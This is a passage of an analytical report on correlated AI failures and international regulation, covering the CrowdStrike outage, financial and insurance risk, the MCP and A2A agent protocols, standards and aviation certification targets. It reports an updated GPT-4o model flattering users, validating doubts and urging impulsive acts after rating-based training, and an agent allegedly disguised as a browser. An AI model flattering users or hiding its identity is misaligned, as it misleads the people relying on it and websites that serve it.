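CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that monitors business computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a small file of new detection rules. The rules referred to a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it was not allowed to access, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had by then disabled 8.5 million machines, less than one per cent of all those running Windows.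 Technicians had to delete the file by hand on many of them.

Airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day, hospitals postponed operations, and many family doctors in England could not open patients' records. China largely escaped because few organisations there used CrowdStrike. The outage was a worldwide correlated accident, not an attack, but it involved ordinary software rather than AI.

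A fault in an AI model spread almost as widely nine months later. OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, with an updated version on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes may have combined to cause this. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

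OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its launch process and released the update. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

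For the argument from aviation, flattery that a model learns from ratings counts as an accident, as does a bias absorbed in training. The case is better evidence of how far a failure can spread than of how much harm it does, since OpenAI gave no count of people harmed. It also shows how little outsiders may know, because OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update in advance and had included too little about the changes in its release notes. A foreign health ministry would have had no warning that the advice its citizens were getting had changed.

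### The outages of September and November 2026

On 3 September 2026 three rival AI services had overlapping outages. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Anthropic's Claude began failing at about 13:23 UTC and SpaceXAI's Grok at about 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error locked some users out of OpenAI's ChatGPT from about 14:43. Claude recovered by 16:16, and some of Grok's services were down for about three and a half hours. Users also reported problems with Google's Gemini, but Google acknowledged no incident.

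Two of the companies may have shared a data centre. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic rents a data centre called Colossus 1 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). But Anthropic described its problem only as an infrastructure issue, and neither company has confirmed a link. OpenAI's routing error looks like a separate fault.

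The timing of outages alone can't show whether they share a cause. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that single outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. How unusual depends on when outages happen. As an invented example, suppose each service has 30 outages a year, each lasting three hours. If they occur at random times, all three services will be down together by chance about once a century. If they occur only during 2,000 busy working hours a year, when demand is high and engineers are making changes, this will happen by chance every five or six years.

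The models were unavailable on 3 September, but they did not give wrong answers. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop, which is mildly reassuring about how much depended on these services that day. However, a firm whose backup was one of the other two lost that backup whether or not the outages had a common cause.

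A longer series of failures followed in November 2026. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a worldwide outage of Microsoft's email and office tools, a network fault that halted departures across the United States for more than four hours, payment delays at JPMorgan Chase, and failures at Apple, Marriott, United Airlines and the National Security Agency. The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said AI was not the source.

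The NSA's failure was indirectly connected to AI. In October, AI helped find serious security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations rushed to install fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not restart properly afterwards, including the NSA's. On his account, the AI worked as intended, and the danger came from many organisations changing their software at the same time.

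| Case | Common cause | Fault in an AI model | Effects in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | One faulty file | No | Yes |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | One update | Yes | Yes |
| AI services, September 2026 | Not established | None reported | Yes |
| Microsoft, JPMorgan and others, November 2026 | No evidence of one | None reported | Yes, at least for Microsoft |

The only direct evidence of a correlated, cross-border accident in AI is therefore a few days of bad behaviour by one chatbot. The CrowdStrike outage is a reason to expect worse if organisations come to depend on AI models as heavily as they do on security software. But a faulty software update caused that outage, so it would support rules for ordinary software as much as rules for AI.

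### How similar models could bring down a market

Financial regulators have worked out in most detail how shared models might do wider damage. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole, and its scientific advisers examined 11 features of AI in a report from December 2025. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) picks out five that might significantly amplify the danger:

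- **Concentration:** developing a leading model costs so much that thousands of companies depend on a few providers.
- **Model uniformity:** many institutions rely on the same model or data, so one flaw can affect them all.
- **Monitoring challenges:** neither users nor authorities can fully follow what a complex system is doing.
- **Excessive trust:** people who have seen AI do one task well give it others for which it is untested.
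- **Speed:** automated reactions spread before anyone can stop them.

The report itself, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, describes the links between these features and a crisis. In order, they run roughly as follows:

1. Banks and funds take advice from similar models, so they buy similar assets, often with borrowed money.
2. Bad news arrives, or someone discovers a flaw in a model. The models all react in the same way, or their users abandon them together. Experiments suggest that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's.
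3. Many holders try to sell the same assets at once, and prices fall.
4. Lower prices reduce banks' capital and the value of the assets that secure loans, which forces borrowers to sell more. Investors rush to withdraw money from funds that can't sell their holdings quickly.

Borrowed money makes the fall worse. Suppose a fund owns shares worth 100, bought with 20 of its own money and 80 borrowed, and its lenders won't let it owe more than four times its own stake. If the price drops by 5 per cent, the shares are worth 95 and the fund's stake shrinks to 15. It may now owe only 60, so it has to sell shares worth 20, about a fifth of what it has left. A single fund would easily find buyers. If a hundred funds had followed the same model into the same shares, they would all have to sell a fifth of them at once, which would push the price down again and force more sales.

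The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown how likely it is. Cecchetti and colleagues identify which features of AI contribute to which sources of risk, but explicitly do not judge how intense each risk is. They point out that financial monoculture is older than modern AI. Risk managers learn the same theory from the same textbooks, and four companies supply more than half of the market for risk-management systems. Flash crashes, in which automated trading makes prices plunge within minutes, have so far mostly reversed and affected few institutions.

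In 2024, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, listed market correlations and dependence on a few suppliers among AI's dangers. A year later it found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and amplify a shock. Canada's securities regulators reached much the same conclusion about heavy reliance on a few models, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*.

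Cecchetti and colleagues mostly propose remedies that a government can apply to its own banks and markets. Supervisors could make banks hold more capital and more assets that are easy to sell, with an extra charge for a bank that uses AI carelessly. Exchanges could widen their use of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far. Central banks could prepare to lend faster and to more kinds of institution. Investment products could carry labels stating how they use AI. Under two further proposals, AI providers would bear part of any loss, and institutions would have to show that they understand the AI they use.

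Cecchetti and colleagues think that existing tools are probably sufficient if supervisors adjust them, but they are less confident about concentration and model uniformity, which may need more fundamental changes. Financial authorities have no power over AI developers, and most of those developers are outside the EU. The report calls global policies on AI "of paramount importance" and compares AI with aircraft, which are useful but heavily regulated worldwide to prevent crashes.

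Finance is nevertheless a poor example for advocates of a treaty. Banking crises cross borders more easily than almost any other kind of accident, yet governments have responded mainly with standards that are not legally binding. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agrees on minimum levels of bank capital, which its members then put into national law. If non-binding standards are good enough for bank failures, advocates of an AI treaty need to explain why they would not be good enough for the AI models that banks use.

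### What insurers do about a thousand claims at once

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because premiums from the many customers who have no accident cover the claims of the few who do. A fault in a shared model could produce thousands of claims in one week. Insurers have two main ways to protect themselves from such simultaneous claims.

One way insurers can limit their losses is to cap what they pay for a single cause. Liability policies usually have an overall limit, and many treat all losses from the same cause as one event. Suppose a supplier's model gives 1,000 customers the same bad advice and each loses $100,000. The total loss is $100 million, but if the supplier's policy pays at most $10 million per event, $90 million remains uninsured. Such a limit gives little protection to an insurer that has sold separate policies to 1,000 hospitals that all use the model.

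Insurers can also exclude AI altogether. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from the technology. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it calls an "absolute" exclusion for some other types of policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. These exclusions apply to isolated claims as well as to many simultaneous ones, so they don't prove that insurers fear correlated failures in particular. Some insurers do sell AI cover, including Munich Re, which has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018.

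The CrowdStrike outage shows that most of a correlated loss can be uninsured. Parametrix, a company that models cloud outages for insurers, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the loss. Selling more insurance would also create a danger, because, as Cecchetti and colleagues warn, if a few insurers took on most of the risk from AI, one large failure could threaten those insurers and spread beyond them.

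Uninsured losses fall on users, the people they serve, and sometimes taxpayers. This gives governments a reason to regulate, but mostly a domestic one. A state can require a hospital to carry insurance against AI errors, just as many states require drivers to carry car insurance, without asking any other state to do the same.

### Who is harmed, and can their own government protect them?

If a faulty product harms only its customers and their patients or passengers, each government can act at home by requiring hospitals and airlines to test new versions before relying on them, keep a backup, or buy a different product. China's experience in July 2024 shows that not using a product fully protects against its faults, though China needed substitutes.

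A government has much less control over a failure that spreads from a system its own people don't use. On 28 April 2025 Portugal lost power because of a failure in Spain, whose grid is connected to its own. AI had no known part in it, but an AI system that mismanaged one country's grid could cause the same kind of blackout in a neighbour that had banned the system. Cecchetti and colleagues add that an AI failure in a power or telecommunications network could paralyse digital payments and trading and cause a financial crisis. The affected country would have the same problem as one whose radio broadcasts are disrupted by a transmitter across the border.

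Correlated AI failures that cross borders are the strongest ground for an international rule, but they don't always call for a worldwide one. Power grids connect neighbouring countries, and most of Europe's grid operators already follow common rules under EU law. Financial systems, however, are connected globally.

The developer's home state has less reason to prevent the harm when more of it would fall abroad. Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and prevents worldwide harm worth *H*, with a share *s* of that harm falling on the home state. A government that counts only its own losses will require the measure if *sH* exceeds *c*, but the world gains whenever *H* exceeds *c*. With *H* = 100, *s* = 0.3 and *c* = 50, the home state would spend 50 to avoid losing 30, so it doesn't require the measure, even though the world would be better off by 50.

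For a product used the same way everywhere, *s* may well be large enough. An American regulator who protects Americans from a faulty update also protects Brazilians, and the developer has its own reasons to act, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering GPT-4o update within days. Faults that appear only abroad are a harder problem. If a model gives wrong drug doses in a language few people in its home country speak, *s* is close to zero, and the home government would be in the same position as Italy in the FM radio dispute.

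A large foreign market can supply the missing incentive without a treaty. The EU can set conditions for selling AI in Europe, and if a developer sells the same version everywhere, other countries benefit too, much as American double-hull rules affected tankers worldwide. But a separate version of an AI model costs far less to make than a separate tanker. The EU also has little reason to test a model in languages that few Europeans speak.

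Contracts protect customers less than they might expect. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike update, put its losses at $500 million and sued. CrowdStrike replied that its contract capped its liability at a few million dollars. A large airline could have bargained over the terms, but a small country's health service has less leverage over a foreign AI developer, and its patients have no contract with the developer.

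### An aircraft over a city and a model served from abroad

People who live under a flight path never agreed to bear the risk of a crash. The airline, the manufacturer and the authority that certified the aircraft may all be foreign. Their government's control of its airspace protects them. The government can demand the aircraft's papers, inspect it on the ground, or keep it out, as dozens of countries did with the 737 MAX.

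A government is in a weaker position when a model reaches its citizens over the internet, because its inspectors can't visit the servers and the developer can replace the model overnight. An aircraft's design doesn't change during a flight, but in April 2025 OpenAI took only about two days to change the advice that people were getting in every country it served. Cecchetti and colleagues argue that authorities should supervise AI together, partly because an AI service is hard to confine to one jurisdiction.

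In another respect the government's position is stronger, because the organisation that puts a model to dangerous use is usually a local hospital, bank or grid operator that the government already licenses. The government can forbid a hospital to let a model set drug doses unsupervised, even if it has no power over the model's developer. Aviation would be roughly comparable if every foreign aircraft needed a local pilot.

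That power doesn't cover people who consult a foreign chatbot directly, as ChatGPT's users did when it began flattering them. Their government could block the service, but some people would get around the block and the rest would lose something they find useful. Direct use for medical or personal advice is therefore more like the aircraft overhead than a hospital's use is, though the users chose it.

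### The case for resilience at home

Resilience means limiting the damage from failures and recovering quickly, whatever caused them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for it in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because organisations adopt technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They think this leaves time to adapt, and that governments should prepare for many kinds of harm instead of trying to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. They argue that such restrictions would be dangerous because many products would then depend on a few models and share their weaknesses.

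This is an argument against limiting who may build AI, which a rule modelled on aviation safety would not necessarily do. The objection still partly applies, because complying with safety rules costs money, and large developers can afford this more easily than small ones. A badly designed treaty could therefore increase the monoculture it was meant to make safe.

The essay also expects adoption to be slow. Cecchetti and colleagues cite figures showing that 13 per cent of EU companies outside finance reported using some form of AI in 2024, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. The share was above 25 per cent in Denmark and Sweden and below 4 per cent in Greece, Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and Romania. Countries were therefore exposed to very different degrees, and the less exposed had time to learn from the others. But a rise of more than half in one year is not slow, and a chatbot update reaches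 its users even if no company adopts it.

The CrowdStrike failure is some evidence that preparation works. The same faulty file hit several large US airlines on the same morning. American Airlines was largely back to normal within a day or two, while Delta was still cancelling flights five days later. No treaty could have made that difference, which cost Delta hundreds of millions of dollars.

The pseudonymous blogger prue (2025), in *AI in Government*, suggests that government departments prepare for AI failures by buying from several developers, mixing large general models with smaller specialised ones, and comparing several models' answers before important decisions. The strictest requirements would apply to courts, national security and essential infrastructure. The precedent is a US Department of Defense requirement, in force from the 1960s to the 1980s, that at least two factories be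 able to make its critical electronic parts. prue would extend this principle to the chips that run AI, most of which come from Nvidia.

A second AI model may offer only partial protection when the first fails, because models from different developers share many errors. Similarly, a second factory for the same chip protects against a fire at the first, but not against a mistake in the chip's design. A backup in a separate data centre is more useful against outages and bad updates. For errors that every model makes, the only real backup is a person who can still do the work, and staff lose that ability if they never practise.

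Resilience is also harder for small states. They can't easily build a substitute for a foreign model, and they may not have anyone who can examine one. Cecchetti and colleagues expect even EU supervisors to struggle to hire experts, because banks and technology companies want them too, and warn that a supervisor with only conventional tools would miss emerging risks. They propose that EU countries pool their resources. The staff shortages that ICAO's audits find in aviation suggest how acute the problem would be outside the EU.

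Small states have some options that don't depend on a treaty. A group of neighbours could share a testing laboratory. A health service could run an openly available model on its own computers, which would stop a foreign developer from changing or withdrawing it without notice, though it would not reveal the model's errors. A government could also accept only models that a larger regulator had approved, as most countries do with aircraft. It would then inherit that regulator's mistakes, and it would still have no right to see the test results, learn about failures in other countries, or ask for a test in its own language. A small state can't obtain these rights by legislating at home, and a large one has little reason to offer them unasked.

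## Does AI need binding rules in order to interoperate?

Governments made the first telegraph and radio treaties largely so that equipment from different makers and countries would work together. AI might need a treaty for the same reason, even if each country could handle AI accidents at home.

Interoperability can be technical or regulatory. AI systems are technically interoperable if they can exchange messages with each other and with other makers' software. Regulatory interoperability means that regulators in several countries accept the same test or certificate. A product can have one without the other. For example, a medical AI system might be able to read hospital records in forty countries while its maker has to repeat the same safety tests for each country's regulator.

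### How AI agents exchange messages

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, often by using other software. Two open protocols have become the usual way to connect agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools such as databases, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents.

Suppose an office manager asks an AI agent to arrange an outdoor lunch in New York, and a local caterer has an agent that takes orders. The weather request below follows an example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The catering order is made up, but its terms come from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that maintains both protocols.

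1. The office's agent asks a weather server for a list of its tools. The server sends back one tool, called "get_weather", with a short description and a note that it needs a city name or zip code.
2. The agent's model chooses the tool, and the agent sends a numbered request containing the tool's name and "New York".
3. The server returns the weather under the same number (72°F and partly cloudy), with a marker that no error occurred.
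4. The agent then downloads the caterer's "agent card" from a standard web address. The card lists what the caterer's agent can do, how to reach it and how to log in.
5. The office's agent sends a message with the order. The caterer's agent opens a task, gives it an identifier, and marks it first as submitted and then as working.
6. The office's agent checks the task until its status changes to completed, and then collects the result, in this case a confirmed order.

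The protocols specify the format of these messages and little else. A server could send the wrong temperature in the correct format. MCP recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse the use of a tool. A2A treats the other agent as opaque, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, so the office's agent has no access to the caterer's model, memory or tools.

Companies developed both protocols. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and also gave it to the Linux Foundation. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, with the support of more than 150 organisations, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

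Use has grown quickly. The Model Context Protocol (2025) blog reported 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits in late 2025, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog reported close to half a billion a month by July 2026. Downloads overstate the number of users, because automated systems fetch the same kit repeatedly. The software company Honeycomb reports that agents now make nearly 20 per cent of the interactive queries on its service, which is stronger evidence of use. A2A has also spread in China, where Huawei uses it to connect its phone assistant to apps.

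Competitors cooperate on a common protocol because it saves them work. If 100 makers of agents each wrote a separate connection to 1,000 tools, they would need 100,000 connections. With a common protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one implementation, or 1,100 in total. A company that kept its own format would mainly cut itself off, as a country with its own telegraph code would have done. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, yet they jointly developed an MCP extension that lets tools display interactive screens, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

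A treaty could also slow changes to AI protocols. ICAO normally needs 18 to 24 months to amend an annex once. The July 2026 version of MCP came about twenty months after the first and was the fifth, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). That version removed the opening exchange that earlier versions had required, so some developers had to rewrite their software. Features that the maintainers plan to remove will keep working for at least a year.

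### The internet spread without a treaty

The internet's core protocols, TCP/IP, are the obvious precedent for voluntary rules. They specify how computers address data, split it into packets and recover lost packets. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that anyone can join, publishes the specifications free of charge and cannot make anyone follow them.

Governments backed an official alternative to TCP/IP, a family of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection that ISO and the ITU's telephone and telegraph committee developed from the late 1970s. From 1990, the United States required its federal agencies to buy compatible equipment. But TCP/IP already worked and came free with popular operating systems, so most customers chose it, and the American government dropped its requirement in 1995.

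The US government, as well as the market, helped TCP/IP succeed. The Department of Defense had paid for much of the research behind the protocols, and it made its own network, the ARPANET, switch to them on 1 January 1983. A government can do a great deal for a standard by funding and using it, without signing a treaty.

Voluntary adoption is slower when early adopters gain little. The internet's original addressing system has too few addresses, and engineers agreed on a replacement, IPv6, in the 1990s. Decades later, only about half of Google's users connect through it. A network that switches early still has to support the old addresses because so many others use them. But the internet kept working during the slow transition, and no government proposed to ban foreign networks that hadn't switched.

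### Does anything in AI resemble radio interference?

If two AI agents use incompatible formats, their owners can fix the mismatch or find other partners. AI would have a problem like radio interference only if one company's choice of protocol or behaviour damaged services that other people depend on.

Automated web traffic may be one area where AI needs binding rules. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that bots accounted for about 35 per cent of its page views but 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. Many of them were collecting material to train AI models. Wikimedia, not the bots' operators, paid for the extra capacity.

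But a website, unlike a radio listener, can block a visitor, limit the number of requests or charge for them. The July 2026 version of MCP makes this easier by putting the name of the requested tool in a message's header, so a gateway can count and limit requests without reading the rest of the message. These defences work only if the website can tell which visitors are agents and who runs them.

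Agent identity is therefore the better candidate for a binding rule. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped on Amazon for its users, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary web browser. Perplexity replied that people have a right to choose their own shopping assistant. Operators can gain by disguising their agents, because websites may treat agents worse than people. This harms the websites and honest operators, whose agents identify themselves and get blocked.

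The protocols solve only part of the problem. Under A2A, an agent card can carry a digital signature, which shows that the holder of a particular key signed the card, but someone still has to establish who holds the key. MCP warns developers that two servers can have the same name, so even a non-malicious agent could confuse them.

Websites faced a similar problem, and private companies largely solved it. Certificate authorities check who controls a website and issue a certificate, and browsers warn users away from sites without a valid one. Google found that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates improperly, and made Chrome stop trusting Symantec's certificates in 2018. A few browser makers could in effect set a condition for market access because almost everyone reaches the web through their products. The makers of the main agents and cloud platforms might do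 the same for agents, but this would also let them exclude competitors.

Amazon and Perplexity could take their dispute to an American court, but a small website has little hope of suing an operator on another continent. Requiring agents to identify themselves truthfully therefore meets much of the test for a binding international rule. The rule is narrow, though, and would mainly target operators who hide on purpose, so it fits only loosely into an argument about accidents. It also resembles the rule against spam that divided governments in 2012, except that an inspector would check who sent a request without having to judge its content.

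The internet's history is a reason to doubt that even real interference would lead to a treaty. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecommunications company tried to block YouTube within the country by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked abroad, and networks around the world sent YouTube's traffic to Pakistan for about two hours. Engineers later developed signatures for routes, but a network that signs its own routes gets little protection until other networks check the signatures. Governments still left the problem to network operators, who have reduced it but not eliminated it.

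A dominant company could also refuse to connect, as Marconi did before the 1906 radio treaty. Meta did something similar when it barred rival general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's business service, effective January 2026. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the ban while an investigation continued. Italy could apply its own law because Meta does business there, whereas Marconi's stations served ships of every flag from coasts that other governments did not control.

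### Tests and certificates that count abroad

Regulatory interoperability requires more from governments, because companies can write the standard a test is based on but cannot by themselves make a regulator accept a foreign test.

Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from December 2023 and describes how an organisation should manage its AI, including how to assign responsibility and assess risks. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) criticises the committee's slow process and the fees charged for most of its documents. The committee's standards typically come up for revision every five years.

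The EU has a formal procedure for giving standards legal effect. Its AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical standards for meeting them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks each standard against the Act and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a listed standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. The standard remains voluntary because a company may prove compliance in another way.

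Only one of these standards, EN 18286, had completed the process by late October 2026. It covers the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI must have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to the database Digital Policy Alert. The standard sets out how a company should organise its work but does not limit how often its AI may be wrong.

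The other standards are late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to let some drafts skip their final vote if national members supported them in an earlier consultation. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this measure exceptional and temporary. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on keeping logs, was still a draft in July 2026, and its *prEN 18282*, on cybersecurity, is planned for publication in January 2027.

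The EU has meanwhile postponed the obligations to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. In *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, Mills (2026) puts the first delay at 16 months. The speed of the standards drafting has also drawn complaints about openness. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

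A European standard can still be useful elsewhere. Britain's national standards body, BSI, has published the European text as a British standard. BSI's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) says that companies using ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system onto the EU's requirements. A British company may therefore need only one set of procedures for its home customers and for the EU. But where the AI Act requires an outside inspection, a foreign inspector's certificate counts only if that inspector's country has an agreement with the EU. This gives governments a reason to make binding agreements, though an agreement can be between two governments rather than worldwide.

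The United States relies more on industry. In February 2026 its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards and open protocols. NIST has also sought advice on how to secure agents, and on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. NIST cannot require companies to follow the resulting standards, but other parts of the government can do so in their contracts.

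### A common file for different laws

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a paper for a machine-learning conference, argues that AI governance needs ISO-like protocols as well as laws. It proposes that each AI system carry a "risk manifest", a file in a standard format that a regulator's computer could read. Each country would keep its own legal limits, and the file would standardise how companies report evidence.

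Their sample manifest describes an imaginary system that helps decide which patients need care first. It records where the training data came from, how much energy the system uses, and that nobody has validated the system for children. It also gives a "disparate impact ratio" of 0.87, which compares how often two groups of people get a favourable result. If one country required a ratio of at least 0.8 and another required at least 0.9, the system would pass in the first and fail in the second, but its maker would have to run the test only once.

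A digital signature on the file would show that nobody had altered the figures, but not that they were true. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to repeat the tests on the same data. They would spread the format mainly through purchasing requirements rather than a treaty, as the US government did with lists of software components.

Critics say that standards can't keep up with AI. Wasi and colleagues suggest a stable core that changes every few years, with add-ons that can change faster. Critics also expect large companies to cope with the paperwork better than small ones. Wasi and colleagues reply that small companies already suffer most from having to follow several incompatible sets of rules. This answers the objection only if regulators accept the manifest in place of their own forms. Otherwise, small companies have one more document to prepare.

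### How trade law gives weight to voluntary standards

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, already encourages governments to use common standards. When a government regulates a product and a relevant international standard exists, it must base its regulation on that standard, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as protecting health. A regulation that pursues such an aim and follows the standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

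A dispute about sardines shows how a voluntary standard can force a change in law. The EU allowed only one species, common in European waters, to be sold as "sardines". A voluntary standard from the UN's food standards body allowed the name for other species if sellers added a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". Peru complained, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on that standard. The EU then had to change its law.

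The same reasoning could apply to AI in a car or a medical scanner. If ISO and the IEC published a reliability test for such products, a government that required a different one might have to defend its choice. The EU could argue, for example, that it needed EN 18286 because ISO/IEC 42001 does too little to protect the people AI affects.

The agreement has three large weaknesses as a basis for AI rules. It covers goods, so it probably does not apply to an online chatbot, which looks more like a service. It recognises standards only from bodies open to all WTO members, and an industry foundation such as the one behind MCP may not qualify. Enforcement has also weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear appeals.

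The agreement limits how governments regulate but does not require them to regulate, so a country with no AI safety rules does not breach it. Unlike ICAO's standards, it sets no minimum. It mainly stops states from demanding something different without good reason, which can make regulation more uniform without making any AI system safer.

### What a common standard does to diversity

A shared protocol can also spread a shared flaw. In the earlier example of 100 agents and 1,000 tools, suppose each of the 100,000 separate connections has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault. About 1,000 will be faulty at any time. If a single protocol with the same 1 per cent chance of a fault replaces them all, the average number of faulty connections is still 1,000, but either every connection works or none does. Public scrutiny might reduce the chance of a fault to 0.1 per cent and the average to 100,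 but all 100,000 connections could still fail at once.

How far a flaw spreads depends on what the standard covers. An interface standard specifies the messages that pass between systems, while a design standard specifies how a system works inside. Every airliner has to use compatible radios, but Boeing and Airbus write their own flight-control software, so the Airbus recall of November 2025 did not ground any Boeings.

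Two security flaws illustrate the difference. Heartbleed, which researchers disclosed in 2014, was a mistake in one free program that websites used to encrypt traffic. It exposed about half a million sites, but sites that used the same encryption protocol through other programs were safe. In 2017 the researcher Mathy Vanhoef found a flaw in the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, and almost every device that followed the standard was vulnerable, whoever had made it. MCP has also had a flaw in the standard itself. Its July 2026 version closed a gap that could have led an agent to confuse one login server with another, and even developers who had followed the earlier version correctly needed the fix.

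Interface standards can nevertheless increase diversity. Because A2A does not depend on the caterer's model, the caterer can replace that model without its customers having to change anything. A hospital with a standard connection to its records could keep a second AI system ready at little extra cost, although the two systems might still share errors. The benefit also depends on the software behind the interface. Developers rarely write their own version of MCP when they can download an official kit, so a bug in a popular kit could spread almost as far as a flaw in the protocol.

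A design standard directly reduces the diversity of AI systems. If regulators required every medical model to use the same approved training data, they might remove some known errors but give every model the same errors that nobody has found yet. Management standards, such as EN 18286, leave developers free to build different systems, though companies that hire the same consultants to help them comply may make similar choices.

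Some standards would make a monoculture easier to see without adding to it. Wasi and colleagues propose that a manifest identify the larger model used to train a smaller one, so that auditors could count the energy used to train both. A hospital could use the same entry to check whether its main system and its backup descend from the same model. Governments could require every AI product to include this information while leaving its maker free to choose any model.

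## Can AI reliability be specified and tested well enough for a binding rule?

A common standard makes AI safer only if it sets a level of reliability and inspectors can tell whether a system reaches it. Aviation regulators have had a numerical target for decades, but they do not enforce it by measuring how often software fails.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

To certify an airliner, its maker lists the ways each system could fail and grades each failure by its effect on the flight. American and European guidance links each grade to a rough maximum frequency:

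| Grade | Worst likely effect | Maximum frequency per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Death or serious injury of a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or about one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives each a limit of about one per billion hours.

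The target is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a system only just meets the target, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years. That figure covers only one system, and each aircraft has many critical ones. The severity grades also depend on human judgement. Boeing, for example, graded a malfunction of MCAS, the program involved in the 737 MAX crashes, as less than catastrophic.

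Littlewood and Strigini point out that the one-in-a-billion requirement excludes software faults. For software, regulators accept a standard called DO-178C, which sets objectives for how engineers write and check a program. The most critical programs have to meet 71 of these objectives, but meeting them does not produce a failure rate. For example, if a program lowers a flap only when the aircraft is slow and the pilot has moved a lever, engineers must run tests showing that each condition can change the result by itself. They must also trace the code back to written requirements.

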